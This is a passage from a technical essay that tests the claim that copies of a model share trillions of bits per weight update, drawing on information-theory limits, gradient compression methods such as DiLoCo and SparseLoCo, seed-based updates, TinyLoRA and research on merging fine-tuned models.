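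Estimates of that surprisal vary with the model and the text. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates it at around 1 bit per token for typical training data. In the Kimi Team's plot, the training error falls from 2.0 to 1.3. If those figures are in nats, as is usual, they equal 2.9 and 1.9 bits, compared with 3.4 to 4 for Samsung's smaller models. At an illustrative 2 bits per token, the batch holds 32 million bits, or 4 megabytes, and the update's nominal size is 500,000 times larger.

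The problem also appears in the total over a whole training run. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens at 67 million per update, or about 230,000 updates. Their combined nominal size is 3.8 × 10¹⁸ bits, while the training text comes to 2.6 × 10¹⁴ bits even at 17 bits per token, and the finished model takes up only 1.7 × 10¹³ bits at 16 bits per weight. If every update had contained its nominal size in new information, each copy would have received 230,000 times as much as its weights can store.

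Even the 32 million bits may overstate how much useful information the copies learn, since some of what surprises a model, such as a phone number or a typing error, won't help it predict anything else. Thinking Machines similarly point out that the total surprisal over a first pass through a dataset is an upper limit on the bits needed to memorise it, and more than a model needs for learning that carries over to new text.

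### Random choices during training

Two copies with the same weights can compute different updates from the same text, because training often involves random choices. For example, a common technique switches off some units at random for each batch, so the update depends partly on which units are off.

The random choices, R, don't change the limit on I(D; G | w) if they are independent of the text. The update may take more bits to describe, up to H(D | w) + H(R), but the extra bits describe only the random choices. *Defending Against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) considers a case where the only randomness is noise that participants add for privacy. Once the data and the starting weights are known, any remaining uncertainty about the new weights comes from that noise. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which uses the same inequality to limit how many new facts a weight update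 can hold, also treats the randomness of training as a separate variable. Copies can share their random choices by sending very few bits if they generate them from a shared seed, which might be 64 bits long.

Random choices matter most in reinforcement learning, where a model writes its own attempts at a problem and receives a reward for each one. The attempts are random draws from a model that every copy already has, so the copies learn only the problems and the rewards from outside. Thinking Machines apply the data-processing inequality to a common form of this training and find that the gradient can hold only about one bit of information about the reward per attempt, however many weights the model has.

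DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, trained on an estimated 5.3 million attempts. At one bit each, the rewards for the entire training run would fit in less than a megabyte. The model has 671 billion weights, so a single update at 16 bits per weight has a nominal size of about 11 trillion bits. But each update used 512 attempts, so it held at most about 512 bits of information about the reward.

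This argument predicts that training should need far fewer adjustable numbers than the model has weights, because the rewards contain so little information. Schulman and colleagues tested this on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, for a total of 320,000 bits. They froze the roughly 8 billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B and trained a small add-on with 3 million weights. Training the add-on reached the same peak accuracy as training all 8 billion.

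A few bits can still make a large difference to what a model can do. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, describes its author's puzzlement that reinforcement learning kept succeeding after he or she had accepted the argument that it should be extremely inefficient. The limit on information is sound, but it doesn't measure how much a model improves.

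### Sending the text instead

The copies could share what they have read by sending one another the text. In the illustrative example, each of a thousand copies reads 16,000 tokens. At 17 bits per token, this text takes up 34 kilobytes. Because all the copies have the same language model, they can use its predictions to compress the text. Standard methods use about as many bits for each token as its surprisal, so at an average of 2 bits, each copy would send about 4 kilobytes. In practice, each copy instead sends a gradient, which takes up two terabytes in its ordinary format, though engineers can compress that too.

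After receiving the text, every copy could compute the complete update, but it would have to process 16 million tokens instead of 16,000, a thousand times as much work. Engineers accept the much larger message because averaging avoids this extra computation.

In an ordinary training run, the copies may not need to send the text. Engineers often store the whole dataset where every machine can reach it and decide in advance which machine will read which part. A copy with access to the dataset and the schedule can look up what the others are reading. H(D | w) is then zero once we also condition on the dataset and the schedule, so by the strict definition the update contains no new information. The update is still useful because the copy hasn't done the calculation.

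In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that standard information theory is a poor guide in such cases because it assumes a receiver with unlimited computing power. One of their examples is a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short seed into a long sequence. For a receiver with unlimited computing power, the sequence contains no more information than the seed. But a receiver with realistic computing power and no access to the seed should be unable to distinguish the sequence from random numbers. Another of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned almost nothing by the standard definitions, even though it learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone.

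This is a serious objection to using the data-processing inequality to measure what copies gain, but it gives less support to counting an update as trillions of bits. Working out a good generator's seed from its output may be practically impossible, whereas these copies routinely compute gradients from text, and computing the update themselves would take a thousand times their usual work. The update gives them the result of that long calculation, but the number of weights doesn't measure the result's value either.

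Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that a receiver with limited computing power can extract from data. A rough estimate adds up the model's surprisal above its final level over the course of training. If the copies' average surprisal is currently 2.2 bits per token and will eventually fall to 2, a batch of 16 million tokens contributes about 3.2 million bits. By this estimate, the copies learn less than the total surprisal suggests, because most of it is noise.

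Sending data can take more bandwidth than sending an update, and it is not always acceptable. McMahan and colleagues designed federated learning for data that people want to keep private or that is large compared with the model. One of the networks in their experiments had 1.66 million weights. At 32 bits each, its update takes up less than 7 megabytes, while a thousand photographs on a phone might take up 3 gigabytes. Here the update's nominal size limits its information content more tightly than the size of the data does. For large language models, the update is much larger than the data, because there are tens of thousands of weights for each token in a batch.

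### Text recovered from gradients

The data-processing inequality gives only a maximum, and a gradient could in principle hold far less information than its batch. Privacy researchers try to reconstruct training text from the gradients that participants share, and their work suggests that the gradient from a small batch can hold most of the batch's information.

*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) reports recovering up to 92.9 per cent of the data from batches of 1 to 32 sequences. *MineGrad* (2026) recovered 98 to 99.8 per cent of tokens from batches of 8 on five collections of text, and 42 to 52 per cent from batches of 64. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128.

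A researcher can guess some words from knowledge of the language alone, so these percentages don't translate directly into bits. But nobody could guess nearly all of an unknown text, so most of what the researchers recovered must have come from the gradient. Recovery may decline with batch size because information is lost when the gradients of many passages mix, or because the information is still there but too difficult to extract. Batches of 128 sequences are also tiny compared with the 4,000 long passages in the illustrative example, so it remains uncertain how close a real update comes to its limit.

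Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, estimated the mutual information between an averaged update and a single participant's data. With 20 participants and a small image-recognition network, it was less than 5 per cent of the information in that participant's batch. In their theory, which rests on assumptions about how gradients vary, the upper limit on this information falls roughly in proportion to the number of participants. The limit also depends on how many independent ways the gradients vary from one example to another. There can be far fewer of these than weights, so the limit doesn't grow in direct proportion to the number of weights.

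An averaged update can reveal little about any one copy's text and a good deal about all the text together, so these results don't imply that the average contains only 5 per cent of everyone's data. Suppose two people each choose a digit from 0 to 9 and announce only the total, which is 9. Either person could still have chosen any digit, so the total reveals nothing about either choice alone, but it reduces the possible pairs of digits from 100 to 10.

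### What is new and what has accumulated

Copies already share everything they learned before their previous synchronisation, so each update passes on only what they have learned since. In Kimi K2's training, each update contained the effect of 67 million tokens out of 15.5 trillion, about one part in 230,000.

Copies share the same amount of new information whether they exchange the changes to their weights or the complete new weights, because a receiver can subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the changes.

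Distillation tries to transfer much more knowledge than an averaged update does. The student usually lacks most of the teacher's knowledge, which may have taken trillions of tokens to acquire, and the teacher's answers have to convey it. Comparing one answer with one update therefore compares a small part of a long training process with the new information from a recent batch.

The digital equivalent of that course is copying the weights file. Kimi announced in 2026 that it would release the 2.8 trillion weights of its model Kimi K3. At 16 bits per weight, the file would be 5.6 terabytes and take about 12 hours to download at one gigabit per second. The copy would have all the original's knowledge without being trained on any of the original's data or on a teacher's answers.

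Trillions of bits is a more plausible estimate of the information in a weights file than in an update. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares GPT-4's storage capacity with the amount of text it was trained on. His rough figures of a trillion weights and 10 trillion tokens give about 3 bits of capacity per token. Kimi K2, at 16 bits per weight, has 1.1 bits per token. Over a whole training run, the nominal size of the weights is therefore similar to the amount of information in the text, although training may not be able to fill all 16 bits of each weight. A single update of the illustrative model has a nominal size of a million bits per token.

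Hinton's 100-bit sentence can represent people either sharing something new or passing on accumulated knowledge. Telling a colleague what you read this morning is something like averaging. The machine equivalent of a professor teaching a student for three years would be copying the professor's weights. Hinton is right that people can't do this, and it is a large advantage of digital models. But the weights have to be copied only once to create each new copy of a model, so this advantage doesn't justify counting trillions of new bits at every synchronisation.

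### When trillions of bits are possible

An update can't hold more information than its nominal size allows or than the text contains. For the illustrative model, these two limits are equal at about 940 billion tokens if each token carries 17 bits, and at 8 trillion tokens if each carries 2. With less text, the information in the text is the lower limit.

Engineers training a large model usually synchronise the copies after every batch, which keeps the amount of text small. Hinton, however, doesn't specify how long the copies spend apart. If 10,000 copies each learn from 100 million tokens between synchronisations, they read a trillion tokens in total. At 2 bits per token, the text holds

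10,000 × 100,000,000 × 2 = 2 × 10¹² bits

This is an eighth of the update's nominal size and twice Hinton's estimate of one bit per weight. The data-processing inequality then allows a single synchronisation to carry trillions of bits. The schedule isn't absurd either, since a copy that learned from 1,000 tokens a second would get through 100 million tokens in about 28 hours.

The figure Hinton gave to Bartlett, trillions of bits a second, is much harder to defend. At 2 bits per token, even one trillion bits a second would require the copies to read 500 billion tokens a second, fast enough to finish all of Kimi K2's training data in 31 seconds.

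The longer schedule gives the copies more time to diverge. If each copy updates its own weights after every 16,000 tokens, it will take 6,250 steps before its changes are averaged with the others'. How much of the 2 trillion bits survives the averaging depends on how far the copies have diverged by then.

The limit of 2 trillion bits also requires the copies to read different text. If all 10,000 read the same 100 million tokens, the limit falls to 200 million bits.

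## How far updates can be compressed

Copies of a language model can train almost as well when they exchange hundreds of times fewer bits than ordinary averaging requires. In some kinds of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular task), a 26-byte update is enough for a large improvement. Engineers developed most of these methods to save on expensive networks, but their experiments also show how far an update can be compressed and still work.

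### Sending the largest changes first

Lin, Han and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Gradient Compression*, found that copies could leave out 99.9 per cent of the gradient at each step if they saved what they left out and sent it later. Each copy follows three steps:

1. It computes its gradient and adds it, entry by entry, to a running total.
2. It sends the largest 0.1 per cent of the entries in that total, with their positions, and resets those entries to zero.
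3. It keeps the other entries, so later gradients add to them until they are large enough to send.

Keeping a running total makes a copy more likely to send consistent changes than noise. Suppose a copy sends the total for any weight once it exceeds 1. If the gradient for a weight is 0.3 at every step, the total reaches 1.2 at the fourth step and the copy sends it. If the gradient alternates between +0.3 and −0.3, the total never exceeds 1 and the copy sends nothing.

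For ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, "Deep Gradient Compression" cut each message from 97 megabytes to 0.35, a factor of 277. Accuracy was 76.2 per cent, compared with 76.0 per cent for ordinary training. Each copy stored the parts of the gradient it did not send. Most weights went 600 to 1,000 steps between updates, and each update was a single number, the sum of all the small changes since the last one.

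Such long delays can reduce accuracy. The basic method lowered it by more than one percentage point on a smaller collection of images. Lin and colleagues recovered the loss partly by holding back only 75 per cent of the entries at first, while the network was changing quickly, then raising the proportion to 99.9 per cent. They also corrected the method's handling of momentum, a common technique in which each update includes a fraction of the previous ones.

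Another early method, signSGD, from 2018, shortens the message without choosing among weights. Each copy sends one bit per weight, giving the direction of the change it has computed. Every copy then moves the weight by the same fixed amount in the majority direction. For a trillion weights the message is a trillion bits, which is the figure Hinton uses. The majority direction can differ from the direction of the mean. If three copies compute changes of +0.3, −0.1 and −0.1, the mean is slightly positive but the majority is negative.

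PowerSGD, from 2019, uses the fact that a layer's weights form a matrix. The gradient for a layer with 10,000 by 10,000 weights has 100 million entries. PowerSGD approximates it as the product of two narrow matrices, P and Qᵀ. With four columns each, P and Q have 80,000 entries in total, 1,250 times fewer. To find them, each copy multiplies its gradient by a Q that all the copies share, and the copies average the results to get P. They adjust P's columns to be perpendicular and of length one. Each copy then multiplies its transposed gradient by P, and the copies average again to get a new Q. Each copy saves the part of its gradient the approximation missed and adds it to its next gradient. The method works well when a few patterns account for most of the gradient.

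### Synchronising less often

Copies can also save bandwidth by synchronising less often. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is the best-known method of this kind for language models. Each copy takes perhaps 100 steps on its own data, then subtracts its new weights from those it had at the last synchronisation. The copies average these differences and apply the result, with momentum, to the old shared weights. Each message is as large as before, but the copies send 100 times fewer.

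*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to DiLoCo. The copies synchronise a few layers at a time instead of the whole network, which lowers the peak load on the connection. They also keep training while the messages travel, and they send each number in 4 bits.

The researchers tested the result by training a model with a billion weights on 250 billion tokens of text. The copies exchanged 4,418 terabytes over the whole run with ordinary averaging and 11 terabytes with Streaming DiLoCo, about 400 times less. Both models ended with a loss (average surprisal on text not used for training) of 2.45. Streaming DiLoCo scored slightly higher on two tests of common sense and about two points lower on a set of school science questions. The researchers estimated that the run would take about 9 hours instead of 1,097 on a connection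 of one gigabit per second.

Even 11 terabytes is about 20 times the size of the training text at 17 bits per token. The data-processing bound therefore allows much more compression, though it doesn't provide a method.

The three changes may also depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tried using only the second change, in which copies train while messages travel, on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Training failed after about 900 steps with one group of settings and after about 500 with another. The researchers concluded that synchronising a few layers at a time is crucial to keeping this kind of training stable.

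### How few bits per number

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google DeepMind and Google Research, 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo in which copies don't wait for one another. The team divided the weights into 24 fragments. At every step, each copy sends one fragment to a central program, which averages those that arrive in time and returns the result. If a copy breaks down, the others continue.

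The team compared this system with ordinary averaging on models of up to 9 billion weights. At that size, the new system had average scores of 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on tests with images, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for ordinary averaging. The new system's image scores were also slightly lower at 2 and 5 billion weights. But when the team trained the smallest model on 1.3 trillion tokens instead of 26 billion, the new system scored higher on both kinds of test, so the differences may be mostly noise.

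In a separate experiment with 2 billion weights, the team shortened the numbers that the copies sent and simulated frequent hardware failures.

| Bits per number | Increase in loss | Average text score | Average image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | – | 55.4 | 36.6 |
| 4 | 0.09% | 55.3 | 34.4 |
| 2 | 32% | 42.6 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 83% | 37.3 | 0.0 |

Quality collapsed somewhere between 4 and 2 bits per weight. Other researchers, however, have trained good models with updates of far less than one bit per weight, so an update to a trillion weights doesn't need 2 trillion bits.

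The bandwidth savings also hold in practice. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), an announcement from Google DeepMind, reports that the team trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. This was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team call that comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning conventional training across regions would pay for faster connections.

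### Combining the methods

*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) combines all these ideas in a method called SparseLoCo. Each copy trains alone for 15 steps, adds the change in its weights to a running total, and sends only the largest entries, at 2 bits each plus their positions. It keeps the rest for later, including the rounding errors.

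Saving the rounding errors probably explains why 2 bits worked for Sarfi and colleagues but failed for Douillard and colleagues at DeepMind. If a copy rounds 0.3 down to zero, a small but steady change is never sent unless the copy saves the difference for later updates. Douillard and colleagues had likewise found that setting small entries to zero made their models worse. Sarfi and colleagues saw no loss of quality when they rounded every entry to 2 bits and saved the errors. The two teams also rounded numbers differently, so the explanation isn't certain.

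Saving the remainder also unexpectedly lets SparseLoCo do without the usual momentum, because a running total of past changes acts much like momentum. DiLoCo relies on momentum at each synchronisation, and without it the loss in these experiments rose from 2.76 to 2.87. Adding DiLoCo's momentum to a method that sends only the largest entries gave poor results.

The experiments used eight copies of a model with 512 million weights and 10 billion tokens of text. Ordinary averaging took 2,445 synchronisations with messages of 1.02 gigabytes and reached a loss of 2.69. SparseLoCo took 163 synchronisations with messages of 17.2 megabytes and reached a loss of 2.70. Each copy therefore sent about 2.8 gigabytes over the run instead of 2.5 terabytes, a nearly 900-fold reduction.

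In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used the method to train a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with enough hardware could join over the internet, and up to 20 participants contributed to each update. Each participant trained for 30 steps and then sent 64 of every 4,096 entries in its update. Each entry took 14 bits, 2 for its value and 12 for its position, so the message averaged 0.22 bits per weight. That is 146 times smaller than a full update in 32-bit numbers, and participants sent it 30 times less often than if they had sent one after every step.

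The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had trained on almost twice as much text in a conventional data centre. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 against 84.3. As Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, the two models differed in their data and training methods. Nobody trained the same 72-billion-weight model without compression, so it is unknown how much compressing the updates affected its performance.

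### Comparing the message with the text

These settings allow each message to be compared with the text the copy had read since the last synchronisation. The table uses 15 bits per token for the smaller model (vocabulary 32,000) and 18 for Covenant-72B (vocabulary 262,208).

| Method and model | Message from one copy | Text it had read | Message ÷ text | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging, 512 million weights | 1,020 MB | 0.98 MB | 1,040 | 2.69 |
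| DiLoCo, 512 million | 512 MB | 14.7 MB | 35 | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, 512 million | 17.2 MB | 14.7 MB | 1.2 | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo with fewer entries, 512 million | 5.45 MB | 14.7 MB | 0.4 | 2.79 |
| Covenant-72B, 72 billion | 2,000 MB | 27 MB | 74 | – |

For the smaller model, SparseLoCo reduced the message to roughly the size of the text without much loss in quality. The original message was a thousand times larger than the text, so almost all of its nominal size was unnecessary. Towards the end of training, a copy could also have compressed its 14.7 megabytes of text to about 3.8 megabytes, since a loss of 2.70 nats is 3.9 bits per token.

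The message for Covenant-72B is still 74 times the size of the text, mainly because the model has 140 times as many weights but each participant processed only 1.5 times as many tokens between synchronisations. Under the same scheme, the message for the illustrative trillion-weight model would be about 220 billion bits, which is about 800 times the 272 million bits of text in a batch of 16 million tokens.

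A compressed update can still carry far more than one answer from a teacher. SparseLoCo's 17.2-megabyte update is about 138 million bits, roughly nine million times the 15-bit maximum for a hard target from a vocabulary of 32,000. But the copy read nearly eight million tokens to produce that update, so it sent only about 17.5 bits per token.

### One seed and one score

Copies that use the same pseudorandom generator can change every weight in a model by exchanging a few dozen bits, because they can send seeds instead of full sequences of numbers.

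Suppose copies A and B both have the weights 2.4, −1.0 and 0.5.

1. A gives the generator the seed 7 and gets the numbers 1, −2 and 1.
2. A adds a small multiple of these numbers to its weights, tries some problems and finds that its score has risen by 0.5. It then restores its old weights.
3. A sends B two numbers, the seed 7 and the score 0.5.
4. B gives its own generator the seed 7 and gets the same 1, −2 and 1.
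5. Both copies multiply these numbers by the score and by a learning rate of 0.2, which gives changes of 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1. Both now have the weights 2.5, −1.2 and 0.6.

If A's score had fallen by 0.5, both copies would have moved their weights the opposite way.

With a 64-bit seed and a 16-bit score, the message is 80 bits, which is shorter than Hinton's 100-bit sentence. It would still be 80 bits if the copies had a trillion weights, but the update itself would take 16 trillion bits in the ordinary format, 200 billion times as many. Only the score contains anything A learned from the problems, because A can choose the seed before seeing them.

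Training a model by scoring random changes to its weights is called an evolution strategy. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that this can work for large models. Researchers had long assumed it could not, because a random change to billions of weights seems very unlikely to help. In each round, Qiu, Gan and colleagues made 30 random changes to a language model, scored each changed model on a set of problems, and moved the weights by the average of the 30 changes, with each change weighted by how far its score was above or below the mean. Earlier work on much smaller networks had used 10,000 or more changes per round.

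The task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 31.2 to 66.8 per cent, while the best of the standard reinforcement-learning methods reached 55.1. They did better than reinforcement learning on all seven models tested, which had between 0.5 and 8 billion weights.

Qiu and colleagues used seeds to save memory, and one main process computed the new weights and then updated all the copies. They did not test copies that exchange only seeds and scores. But each copy could have rebuilt the update from 30 seeds and 30 scores, which would take 2,400 bits at the sizes in the example. A full update for Qwen-2.5-7B takes about 122 billion bits.

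*Federated Full-Parameter Tuning of Billion-Sized Language Models* (2023) describes FedKSeed, a system that communicates in this way. Participants on separate devices start with the same pretrained model. A central server, which doesn't hold the model, keeps a fixed list of K seeds and a running total for each. At the start of a round, the server sends the seeds and totals to the participants, who use them to rebuild the current model. Each participant then repeatedly picks a seed from the list and an example from its own data, and measures how steeply the error changes when the weights move in that seed's random direction. The server adds these measurements to its totals. This communication takes under 18 kilobytes, whereas a full update for a billion weights takes two gigabytes.

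Because the list of K random patterns is fixed, a participant who has been away needs only K totals to catch up and doesn't have to repeat every step it missed. The fixed list also limits what the model can learn. Every weight can change, but the total change is always a weighted sum of the same K patterns, so a full-size update may have only K adjustable numbers.

### Thirteen trainable numbers

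In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues asked how small K can be. Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines had already matched full reinforcement learning with an add-on of 3 million weights. Morris and colleagues went down to 13 numbers (26 bytes) with a method they call TinyLoRA.

For each matrix W in the model, the method first finds the strongest patterns in the existing weights, using a standard factorisation into matrices U, Σ and V. It then computes new weights:

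W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

The matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and never change. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many layers can share. Any copy with the same original model and random matrices can compute the whole update from these few numbers, just as copy B rebuilt an update from a seed and a score.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and rewarded it for correct answers. With 13 trainable numbers, its accuracy rose from 76 to 91 per cent, and with 120 it reached 95. When they instead trained the same 13 and 120 numbers by supervised learning, in which the model imitates written solutions, accuracy reached only 83 and 84 per cent. Supervised learning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

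Their explanation is that the rewards contain at most one bit per attempt, whereas a model that learns from written solutions has to absorb every detail because nothing indicates which ones matter. On GSM8K, the model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes. The rewards therefore contained at most 90,000 bits, while the 13 trained numbers hold 208 bits.

Part of the 15-point gain in the first series of experiments may have come from learning how to present an answer. In a second series, with a different prompt format, the same model scored 88.2 per cent on GSM8K before any training and 91.8 per cent with 13 trained numbers. The gains on harder tests were more convincing. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the average score rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent with 13 trained numbers and to 53.2 per cent with 196, compared with 55.2 per cent when all 7.6 billion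 weights were trainable.

Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trainable numbers, and Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many as Llama models to reach the same performance. Qwen's original training data may have included similar problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training only has to change its style, for example by making its solutions longer. This is plausible because 26 bytes can hold only four or five words of ordinary text.

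Reinforcement learning may leave most weights unchanged even when all of them are free to change. Morris and colleagues cite 2025 research by Mukherjee and others, which found that the updates from reinforcement learning are small and relatively sparse. Copies could then send only the weights that had changed. In a model with a trillion weights, each changed weight would take 56 bits, 40 for its position and 16 for its value. If 1 per cent of the weights changed, the message would be 560 billion bits, about 29 times smaller than a full update. This saves much less than TinyLoRA does, but it doesn't restrict what the model can learn.

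Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, is a harder case because the model starts with no knowledge to adjust. In pretraining, these teams compared compressed methods with ordinary averaging only on models with up to 9 billion weights, about a hundredth as many as the illustrative model. SparseLoCo's smallest messages were 5.45 megabytes, about 200,000 times the size of the 26 bytes that improved Qwen's mathematics, and they still raised the loss from 2.69 to 2.79.

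## What averaging needs from the copies

Averaging works if the copies have the same layout, start from the same weights and synchronise before they drift far apart. The copies in the DiLoCo and SparseLoCo experiments met these conditions, training alone for at most about 100 steps between synchronisations. Even then, averaging shrinks any change that only one copy makes, and beyond a certain number, extra copies hardly speed up training.

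### Two good networks with a bad average

Averaging weights requires networks with the same layout, and even then the average of two good networks can be useless.

One example is a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by its weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. The output is the sum of the two values passed on. The task is to give a number's absolute value, so both 3 and −3 should produce 3.

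| Network | Weight of unit 1 | Weight of unit 2 | Output for 3 | Output for −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B both do the task perfectly. In A, unit 1 handles positive numbers and unit 2 handles negative ones, while in B the roles are swapped. Averaging their weights produces a network that outputs zero for every input.

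A layer of 10 units has 3.6 million possible orders, and layers in large models have thousands of units, so two networks that start from different random weights will almost certainly arrange their units differently. If they start from the same weights, each unit begins with the same role in both. Two copies of A might train to weights of (1.1, −1.0) and (0.9, −1.2). Their mean, (1.0, −1.1), still gives nearly the right answers.

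One network can sometimes be rearranged to match another. Swapping B's two units turns it into A, and the average is then perfect. Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, describes a November 2026 result by Cheng and colleagues, who found that a simple rotation and scaling can let neurons from one language model work in another. If this extends to whole networks, a shared starting point may be convenient but not required. But moving some neurons into another model is an easier test than averaging all the weights of both. Trask also speculates that separately trained models might have 99.99 per cent of their neurons in common.

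### How long copies can train apart

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle and colleagues devised a test of whether two copies are still close enough to average:

1. Train a network for some number of steps, then make two copies.
2. Finish training each copy on the same data, but in a different order and with different random alterations to the images.
3. Measure the error of the networks on the straight line between the two results, that is, of every weighted average of their weights.

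If the error doesn't rise along the line, the two copies are linearly mode connected, and their average is about as good as either of them. If it does rise, there is a barrier between them, as there is between networks A and B. A quarter of the way from A to B, the weights are 0.5 and −0.5 and the outputs are half what they should be, and by halfway the outputs have fallen to zero.

Standard image-recognition networks pass this test if they are copied after a short period of training, according to *Model Merging* (2026), an overview of the field. Starting from the same partly trained network therefore often works even when starting from the same random weights is not enough. This favours Hinton's argument, since he usually has in mind copies of a model that has already learned a good deal. However, Frankle's copies learned from the same images, and copies trained on different text could drift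 further apart.

In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned many copies of one pretrained model with different training settings, then averaged their weights into what they called a model soup. The soup was often more accurate than the best single model in it, and running it took no more compute than running one model. But all the models in the soup had been fine-tuned on the same task.

### Merging models that learned different skills

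In an interview published by the University of Manitoba (2026), the host recalled Hinton asking people to imagine a thousand university students who each learn something different over a year, and comparing AI to "all thousand of them together". The closest experimental test of this idea is model merging. Researchers fine-tune copies of one base model into experts on different tasks, then combine the experts' weight changes once, after fine-tuning.

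*Essential Subspace Merging for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) merged five experts with 3 billion weights each, one each for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety. The experts averaged 48.5. TIES, an established merging method that trims the weight changes from training and reduces conflicts between them, produced a model that scored 36.8. The best method that yields a single fixed model scored 45.4, 94 per cent of the experts' average.

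Those percentages overstate how much of the new skill survived, because the base model could already do some of the tasks. If it had scored 30, for example, the experts would have gained 18.5 points from their training, and TIES would have kept 37 per cent of that gain and the better method 83 per cent. A further version reached 47.6, but it stored separate parts for each task and chose among them as needed, so it was no longer one averaged model.

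Some merged models do better than their experts. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) gave extra training to five experts based on an 8-billion-weight Llama model and five based on a 9-billion-weight Gemma model to prepare them for merging. The researchers divided the merged model's score on each test by the score of the expert for that test. The best merged models averaged 102.9 per cent for Llama and 104.6 per cent for Gemma. This average can hide losses, since a model that doubled one expert's score and reached only 80 per cent of each of the other four experts' scores would average 104 per cent. But the results suggest that five sets of skills can fit in one set of weights with little overall loss if the experts are prepared for merging.

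Results are less encouraging when nobody has planned the division of labour. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) took four language models, each with twelve fine-tuned versions whose training objectives overlapped or even conflicted, and tried six ways of merging each model's versions. Only the oldest and simplest method, Task Arithmetic, reliably improved performance on the sixteen tests. Task Arithmetic adds up the fine-tuned versions' weight changes, multiplies the sum by a constant and applies the result to the base model.

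Longer training can make experts better individually but worse to merge. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), image-recognition experts averaged 88.4 per cent accuracy after 256 training steps and 90.0 per cent after 2,048. Yet with three common methods, merging the 256-step experts gave a model about 3 per cent more accurate than merging the 2,048-step experts. Language models of 220 million to 3 billion weights showed the same pattern, with merging working best after an intermediate amount of training.

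This may not hold for every method. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) repeated the test on newer kinds of language model, fine-tuning small add-ons instead of all the weights, and found that the best training length depended strongly on the method used to merge the experts.

These studies merged between five and twelve experts, far fewer than a thousand, and the better results needed specialised methods, not a plain average. If a thousand copies each took a full course and averaged their weights only at the end of the year, there is little reason to expect that the averaged model would retain most of what they had learned.

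If the copies instead average throughout the year, synchronising after every step, they never diverge, and together they amount to one student who attends every course at once.

### Changes that only one copy makes

Even when copies synchronise often enough to prevent drift, averaging dilutes a change that only a few of them compute. Hinton says in the podcast passage published by CEOInterviews that the copies change their weights "by the average of what everybody wants". If only one copy in a thousand has read something that calls for a change, the average is a thousandth of that change. For example, if a weight is 2.4 in all 1,000 copies, and one copy computes a change of +0.5 while the rest compute zero, the mean change is +0.0005 and the weight rises to 2.4005.

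If 1,000 copies each study a different subject and the learning rate stays the same, they need 1,000 averaged steps to move as far in each subject as one copy working alone would move in a single step. One machine could cover all the subjects in turn in the same number of steps, so averaging saves no time unless the engineers raise the learning rate.

How much the average can be scaled up depends on how much the subjects overlap. With 1,000 copies, multiplying the average by 1,000 is the same as adding up the changes. If every subject affected a separate set of weights, this would give each subject its full effect. But some changes are common to all the copies. A weight that every copy would have raised by 0.1 would go up by 100, which would probably ruin the model.

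A higher learning rate also doesn't separate one copy's knowledge from noise. If the other 999 copies compute random changes of about 0.05 up or down instead of zero, those changes typically sum to about 1.6 in one direction or the other, about three times the single copy's 0.5. Raising the learning rate scales both by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. The 0.5 would stand out from the noise only over many updates, if the same copy kept computing it while the random changes cancelled out.

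Most large models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that partly corrects for dilution. Adam divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a weight that only one copy's text affects can move at nearly its normal speed. But if the other copies' gradients for that weight are noisy, the noise raises the typical size and weakens the correction.

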